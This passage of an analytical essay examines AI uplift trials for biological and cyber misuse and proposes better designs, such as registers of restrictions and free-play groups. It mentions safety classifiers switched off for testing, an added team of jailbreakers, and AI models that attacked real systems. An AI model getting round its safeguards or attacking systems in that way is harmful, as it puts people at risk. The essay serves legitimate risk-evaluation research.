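On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, but a final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for only three and two of them, respectively. Even the gap on the first attempt is weak evidence that AI helped, because if AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about 26 per cent of the time.

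The expert help probably made uplift look smaller, because it gave the comparison group advice that a lone attacker wouldn't have. The gap narrowed on the second attempt, which fits this explanation, but one person's result could account for the change. Romero-Severson and colleagues warned against taking the comparison group's success at face value.

They concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size). They argued that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. Watching people work can also reveal why AI helps or fails. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

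This is a good argument for recording more than whether people succeed. It is a weaker argument against large samples, since random assignment is meant to handle differences between people. A detailed account of ten volunteers can show how AI misleads someone about a machine, but not how many more attackers would succeed with AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues agreed that larger studies are better, other things being equal. To detect a success that happens about 1 per cent of the time, they suggested starting with around 100 people in the AI group. But a group of that size would have only a 63 per cent chance of containing even one such success:

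1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that few or none of the comparison group can complete, because otherwise AI has little room to improve the result. If a task is too easy, they suggest adding obstacles such as a short deadline, missing materials or mislabelled samples, which people without AI might struggle to diagnose. Obstacles chosen because they defeat the comparison group will tend to exaggerate uplift, unless real attackers would face them too. The researchers also ask for a task that matches an explicit threat profile, which would limit this bias if organisers required the obstacles to match it as well.

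### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their tasks were so hard that most people failed with or without AI. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless substitutes. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

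Participants had considerable freedom within each task. The organisers gave them a goal but no method, allowed unlimited attempts, and made them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (separate systems that block dangerous requests) turned off.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A very large uplift is therefore unlikely for novices like these under the same conditions, but a smaller one is possible.

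The researchers had expected far more successes, and sized the trial on the assumption that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that more people with AI than without it had completed 21 of them.

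The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it agrees with the step-by-step results, and a small benefit seems more likely than none.

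These are the main restrictions and artificialities in the trial, with their likely effects on the measured difference between the groups.

| Feature of the trial | Likely effect on measured uplift | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that few people could finish in eight weeks | Smaller | Fairly high |
| Four hours of training in using AI | Smaller than for practised users | Moderate |
| No messages, email or questions to other people | Larger, if AI replaces a human adviser | Low |
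| No study outside the sessions | Either | Low |
| Materials and a working laboratory supplied | Either | Low |
| Classifiers off | Avoids an underestimate for attackers who can get round them | High |

The effect of the time limit is harder to judge than the effect of difficulty. People with AI had got further by the end, so a longer trial might have turned their lead into more completed sequences, or it might have let the comparison group catch up. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to be longer, but their trial can't show which would happen.

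The effect of training is also uncertain. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, though the work includes checking whether cells look healthy. More skilled users might have got more help. But people who used AI more heavily weren't noticeably more likely to grow cells successfully, so practice alone may not be enough.

The ban on human help suits a threat profile of a lone novice with no contacts, but it denies any other attacker an obvious source of advice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that novices benefit from watching a skilled person. If so, a friend with laboratory experience might have helped the comparison group a great deal. The same friend might also have spotted the AI's mistakes for the AI group, so it isn't certain whether the ban raised or lowered the measured uplift.

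The organisers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but both groups asked for the right ones at about the same rate. This suggests that AI didn't help much with choosing materials. The trial didn't test whether AI would help someone buy them or set up a laboratory. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could have completed such a project on their own.

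The organisers handled several other sources of bias well. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work together, so the staff who tested the samples couldn't tell who had used AI. Thirteen people with AI and 12 without dropped out or missed too many sessions. Only four people in the comparison group admitted to using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so there is little sign that people were discouraged by being denied AI.

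Industry had some influence on the study. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the board that advised on the design and authorised publication. But Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

Their main caveat is that participants used AI models from mid-2025. Two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences, which made the DNA task particularly hard, and the researchers note that newer specialist systems make fewer such errors. They say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which is needed to decide whether to release a newer model.

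### Company reports and cyber exercises

AI developers also describe uplift trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Outsiders often cannot judge the restrictions in these trials. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as an example of a report that omits important details of its methods for safety reasons. Hong and colleagues list an earlier laboratory study by Anthropic among those that were very small, short or both.

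Developers have good reason to keep dangerous questions and answers secret, but when they leave out details of their methods, readers cannot tell whether the reported uplift is overestimated or underestimated.

Organisers of cyber exercises face a similar problem with realism. One expert running a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that making the practice networks realistic enough was a big challenge, and asked "who cares about the uplift that's given?" if they aren't.

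A practice network with no defenders favours the attacker. Real defenders might notice an intruder and shut off access, so success rates on an undefended network will usually be too high. The effect on uplift is less certain. If defenders would stop attackers with and without AI equally often, leaving them out enlarges the difference between the two groups' success rates but not the ratio. If AI makes attackers clumsier and easier to notice, leaving defenders out exaggerates its value by either measure. If AI helps attackers hide, or finish before anyone reacts, an undefended network could conceal some of that value.

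### How common are these problems?

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues show that practitioners in several fields recognise these problems, but not how often they occur. The researchers grouped the responses into nine challenges, including narrow tasks, unrepresentative participants, secret AI use and models that change during a study, but didn't report how many of the 16 experts raised each one.

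The sample also included only one person who worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to recruit more. The researchers approached 53 people, and 16 took part. Three of the 16 studies the participants discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. If studies that stay private differ from the rest, the interviews may give a poor picture of how developers test their own models.

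The interviews are also not fully independent of the studies above. Hong co-wrote the interview paper, as did Ella Guest, who worked on the RAND exercise. The paper benefits from their practical experience, but its agreement with those studies about what can go wrong is weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be.

One expert said that those deciding whether to release a model often want to know how well people will use it after several years of practice, which an exercise lasting a few weeks can't show, even with better controls.

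Payment also can't reproduce the commitment of someone who wants to cause harm. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, which was probably enough to keep most of them coming. More determined people might persist long enough to succeed without AI, which would reduce the uplift, or might work harder to get useful answers from it, which would increase the uplift.

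### Where the comparison with a control cell fails

In these four studies, the organisers fixed most of their restrictions before anyone began, usually for safety, cost or consistency. There is no sign that they tightened the rules because people with AI were doing too well. In Millennium Challenge 2002, by contrast, the control cell took options away from Red after Red had sunk much of the fleet.

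When organisers did step in, they usually helped attackers who were failing. Mouton and colleagues added a team of jailbreakers, and Romero-Severson and colleagues gave advice to people who were stuck. On the second day, Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were meeting it. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level because the small quantities of material they had supplied made the original mark unrealistic.

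The organisers changed the pass mark late, but they did so before learning who had used AI, and the change applied to everyone. It would be alarming if they had known whom it helped, as the controllers in Millennium Challenge always did when they made a ruling.

Most of the restrictions also applied to both groups, whereas the control cell restricted Red to help Blue. Restricting both groups makes deliberate bias less likely, but not accidental bias. The clearest exceptions are the safeguards and the missing AI tools, which limited only the people with AI. Even these restrictions don't seem intended to protect a result. OpenAI was testing its own product, yet it gave the experts a version without refusals, which made uplift easier to find, and reported that it might have found some.

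Umpires' rulings also matter less during most uplift exercises. OpenAI's graders scored finished answers, so a grading mistake couldn't change what a participant did next. The trial by Hong and colleagues was partly an exception, because participants had to pass the first task, or spend ten days trying, before starting the others, and had to keep their cells alive before trying to produce a virus. A wrong ruling at either point could have left someone with less time for the later tasks.

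The nuclear plant tests are closer to these four studies than Millennium Challenge is, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in advance which weapons its mock attackers would go without. But an official admitted that the attackers would have won too often with the full set. The organisers of the four studies have made no such admission, and most of their published reasons are ones that a careful researcher with no stake in the answer could also have had.

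## How can an uplift exercise restrict its attackers and still report a sound finding?

An uplift exercise can restrict its attackers and still report a sound finding if the organisers claim only what those attackers showed, and record enough for readers to judge what freer attackers might have done. In the biological exercises, it was often unclear which way a rule had biased the result. Better records would help, and so would some changes to how organisers run the exercise.

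A made-up trial with a harmless task illustrates the main measures. Two hundred people who know nothing about electronics try to build a radio from loose parts, and half of them can use an AI system. An attempt succeeds if the radio picks up a test broadcast from a transmitter elsewhere in the building. The task stands in for any hands-on project that is difficult for a novice.

### Start with the purpose and the attacker

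Organisers should write down their question and threat profile before they write any rules, because they can't tell which rules are restrictions until they know what the real attacker could do. In the radio trial, the question is how much more often an attacker would succeed with AI. The attacker is a lone novice with $300 and a month, who wants a working radio and doesn't care how it is built. A ten-day time limit restricts this attacker, but a ban on $1,000 test equipment does not.

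AI developers often leave the attacker vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. One policy described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, and some didn't describe an attacker at all.

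Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Developers would choose the attacker's tiers first, then design a test to match. For example, if the attacker has $5 million, a test with a tiny computing budget will probably underestimate what the attacker could do.

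The six attributes make a good checklist, but the tiers are too coarse to replace a plain description. One tier for time runs from a week to a month, so the radio trial's ten days and the attacker's month would both fall in it. The tiers are also easy to misapply. Zhang puts a person with little experience of AI beyond consumer tools in the tier for people who run their own models. The taxonomy also leaves out the attacker's aims, which affect the methods they would accept. For example, someone building a radio in secret wouldn't ask for help at a radio club.

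### A register of restrictions

A register records each restriction in an exercise, including any that the organisers noticed only afterwards. Here is a short one for the radio trial:

| Restriction | Reason | When it began | Whom it affected | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parts from old radios | The organisers wanted to test building, not repair | Before the trial | Both groups | Larger, if this is the easiest route without AI |
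| Ten days instead of a month | Budget | Before the trial | Both groups | Either |
| Batteries only, no mains power | Safety | Before the trial | Both groups | Little or none |
| The AI can't examine photographs | Privacy of other participants | Before the trial | AI group only | Smaller |
| No wire from the transmitter to the radio | The trick works only inside the building | Day four | Five people who had tried it, four of them with AI | Smaller, but more accurate |
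| No advice from radio clubs | Nobody thought to allow it | Before the trial, but noticed afterwards | Both groups | Larger, if AI replaces such advice |

The dates matter because organisers who make a rule on day four may already know who is winning. They should also write down the likely effect of each rule before they see the results, when they have less reason to explain away an awkward result. An outsider could fill in the last column independently, and any disagreement with the organisers would show readers which effects are uncertain.

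Van Riper compiled a similar list for Millennium Challenge 2002, but only from Red's side. A register should draw on both sides.

The last column gives the direction of each restriction's effect but not its size, so readers can't add the effects up. The column is most useful when the directions agree. If every important restriction probably made uplift look larger and the trial still found almost none, the true uplift is probably small. The radio trial's restrictions point in different directions, so readers can't tell from its register whether a measured uplift of 14 points would be higher or lower than the true uplift.

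### Resetting without erasing a result

Organisers sometimes need to move attackers to a position they failed to reach or have already passed. They can do this by branching, which means recording what happened in free play, then resetting the exercise and treating whatever follows as a separate test.

Suppose that after ten days 40 people with AI and 20 without it have wired their radios correctly. Of these, 24 and 10 respectively have also tuned them and picked up the broadcast. The organisers want to know more about tuning, but only 60 people got that far. They record the result, give everyone a correctly wired radio and run a tuning test:

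| Test | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a whole radio | 24% | 10% | 14 points | 2.4 |
| Tune a radio that staff have wired | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 |

If the organisers had handed out radios that were already wired on day six and reported only the final count, readers would have seen something like the second row. They wouldn't have learned that most people fail at the wiring, or that AI doubles the success rate at that step.

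When organisers reset an exercise, they should record the score at that moment, what they changed, who ordered the change and why. Otherwise they may lose the earlier result, as Anderson and Dilegge say happened when the controllers in Millennium Challenge refloated the fleet. Organisers should never add successes from after the reset to the free-play total.

Even with the equipment reset, participants will have spent ten days learning about radios before the tuning test, and those with AI may have learned more. New participants, randomly assigned, would give a cleaner test of tuning but cost more. Starting fresh is easier when the attackers are AI models, because researchers can restart them from a saved point, as Anthropic did after its models attacked real systems.

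### A standardised group and a free-play group

The 200 radio builders all have the same task, rules, time limit and scoring, so the comparison between people with and without AI is fair. However, it does not test the routes that the rules closed.

The organisers could therefore recruit 40 more people and randomly give half of them AI. This free-play group gets the full month and may use any method that is safe, legal and within the attacker's means, including taking apart old radios or visiting a club. Even a small group is useful for discovery. If one attacker in ten would think of a particular route, the chance that at least one of 20 people does is:

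1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The same group is too small to measure uplift precisely. Suppose eight of the 20 people with AI succeed, and four of the 20 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 8 points worse with AI to 48 points better. For the standardised group's difference of 14 points, the range is about 4 to 24 points better.

Organisers can use a standardised group to estimate uplift on the set task, and a free-play group to show that another route exists and can work. They shouldn't merge the two groups' results, because the participants have different rules and amounts of time. If the free-play group finds an important route, the next standardised trial can include it.

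Forty people are also too few to show how much the restrictions changed uplift. Researchers would have to compare uplift between the two groups, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing this kind of difference takes about four times as many people as testing a single effect.

Free play is harder to arrange in a biology laboratory, where each method may need its own equipment. Researchers who advised on *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that supplying more than one method might not be feasible. Participants can choose their methods more freely in a paper planning exercise, but many of these researchers doubted that such exercises are a good guide to what people could do in practice. A planning exercise could still identify routes to test in practice later.

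### Scoring and overruled decisions

Researchers need to set the radio trial's scoring rule before anyone starts. For example, a listener writes down a ten-word message from each radio, and eight correct words count as a pass. Staff label the radios with random numbers so that the listener can't tell who had AI. Under the trial guidelines, researchers should also shuffle the order of the work, use scorers who have no other role in the study, and measure how well the scorers agree.

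Researchers may still discover that a rule was unreasonable, as Hong and colleagues did with their original pass mark for producing a virus. Under the guidelines, researchers should not change measures partway through, but if they must, they should report the results under both the old and new measures. Reporting both lets readers see how much the change mattered.

A log of overruled decisions does the same for individual rulings. Each entry gives the original ruling, the new one, who changed it, why, and whether that person knew which group would benefit. On day four of the radio trial, five people had passed the listening test by running a wire from the transmitter to their radios. The lead scorer cancelled those passes, and none of the five later built a working radio.

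With the five passes restored, the success rates would be 28 per cent with AI and 11 per cent without it, a difference of 17 points instead of 14. Readers who think the lead scorer was wrong can use the higher figure.

### A statement from the attackers

Participants can help complete the register, because they know what they wanted to try. After the trial, but before the organisers announce the results, each person could anonymously report what the rules stopped them from doing.

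Suppose 30 people without AI and 10 people with AI say they would have visited a radio club. This would suggest that missing the club's advice hurt the group without AI more and made uplift look larger. It isn't proof, since some of those people might never have gone, or might have received bad advice.

The free-play group could also write a short statement on whether the trial gave the attacker in the threat profile a fair chance. The organisers would publish it with the main report and could add a reply, but they couldn't edit it. If they thought a passage was dangerous, an outside reviewer would decide whether to remove it.

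Attackers can be wrong about why they failed, and some may exaggerate, so their statement shouldn't overrule the results. But readers should be able to see the attackers' objections alongside the findings.

### What current guidance asks for

Researchers planning an uplift exercise can already use the 33 trial guidelines, STREAM's 28 reporting criteria and Zhang's taxonomy. This table compares them with the measures above.

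| Measure | Trial guidelines | STREAM | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat profile before the design | Partly: the population and hypotheses, but not an attacker | Partly: the report must give the type of attacker | Yes, except for aims |
| Register of restrictions | Partly: departures from the plan, and limits on generalising | Partly: major limitations and active safeguards | Partly: how the test environment matches the attacker's |
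| Branching after a reset | No | No | No |
| Added free-play group | No | No | No |
| Scoring rules fixed in advance | Yes | Partly: the report must say when developers set their thresholds | No |
| Blind scorers | Yes | Partly: the report must say whether scorers were blind | No |
| Log of overruled decisions | Partly: a dated log of decisions about data, and who had authority | Partly: how scorers settled disagreements | No |
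| Statement by the attackers | No | No | No |

The trial guidelines are most thorough on scoring. Researchers who follow them also choose one main measure of success in advance and disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing. But they come from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology, where participants usually aren't looking for a way around a defence. That may be why the guidelines include no procedure for recording which routes a study closed to its participants.

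STREAM's criteria are for tests of an AI model working alone, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the task, describe any training in using AI, and say whether the model's safeguards were on. The criteria cover only reporting, so a developer could meet them by fully describing a badly flawed test.

STREAM's closest equivalent to an attackers' statement is a required description of notable disagreements about what the results mean, but the developer writes it. Developers must also say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

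Zhang's proposal goes further on outside checks: independent auditors would compare each test with the developer's stated threat profile, and a public registry would show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested. The auditors could catch a mismatch between the profile and the test, but they would also need a register of changes made during the test.

### Cost and small samples

Keeping a register and a log takes little work, since staff already know what rules they made and when. STREAM reports that many of the sample entries written for its own criteria needed only a few sentences. Branching and free-play groups are much more demanding, because they need extra participants, materials and time.

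The trial guidelines acknowledge that some teams will find the full list demanding, but warn against adopting only part of it, since strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. This is true of the final result, since blind scoring can't correct for assigning people to groups badly. But a team that can manage only a register should still keep one, because it helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

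Small samples are harder to fix. For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to reduce false alarms. The radio trial's p-value of about 0.01 meets the usual threshold but not the stricter one. Researchers would need about 185 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 24 per cent under the stricter threshold, compared with about 110 under the usual one.

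The stricter threshold makes sense for a company advertising the benefits of its product, but in a safety test it makes researchers more likely to miss real uplift, which may be the more dangerous mistake. The guidelines also require researchers to report the range of plausible effects. For the radio trial that range is 4 to 24 points, which is much more informative than the word "insignificant" to someone deciding whether to release a model.

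### Dangerous information and flaws in the test

A public register of forbidden methods could help real attackers, because it may show them methods worth trying. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators need to be able to decide when to withhold safety-critical data, findings that would help malicious people, and test questions whose release might contaminate later tests.

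Organisers can keep a full register private and publish a shorter one. In a public entry, they might say that they closed one route before the trial for safety reasons, that this mainly affected people without AI, and that it probably made uplift look larger. Readers could then allow for the restriction without learning the route.

Someone independent should check any details withheld from the report, because the organisers could otherwise use secrecy to hide embarrassing ones. Under STREAM, developers can leave out sensitive information if they show it to an outside body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The free-play group's discoveries need the most care, since they may include methods that nobody had thought of before.

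Free play also rewards people for finding flaws in the test. The wire in the radio trial worked only because the transmitter was in the same building, whereas the attacker in the threat profile would be miles from one. The organisers were right to ban it, but someone who doesn't know the group assignments should decide such cases. A trick that would also work outside the test is a finding, even if the people who wrote the rules object to it.

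### What researchers have tried

Some of these measures are already in use. Hong and colleagues fixed their main comparison in advance and used blind scorers. Mouton and colleagues wrote their attacker scenarios first and added a team of jailbreakers, which is a partial precedent for a free-play group.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports that AI developers had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Such a comparison can show what developers disclose, but not whether disclosure leads them to run better tests.

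The trial guidelines are new as a package, and nobody has yet shown that following them improves research on AI. Some of the individual practices have more support. For example, the guidelines cite evidence that journals publish more reproducible results when they require authors to share their data. Zhang's taxonomy is still a proposal, illustrated with two invented attackers.

The full register, planned branching with human participants, the paired free-play group and the attackers' published statement are also proposals for uplift exercises. The register would be the easiest to test. Two teams could separately fill one in for the same trial, without seeing its results, and compare answers. If they often disagreed about whether a rule made uplift look larger or smaller, readers should give that column little weight, but they could still use the record of what the organisers did and when.
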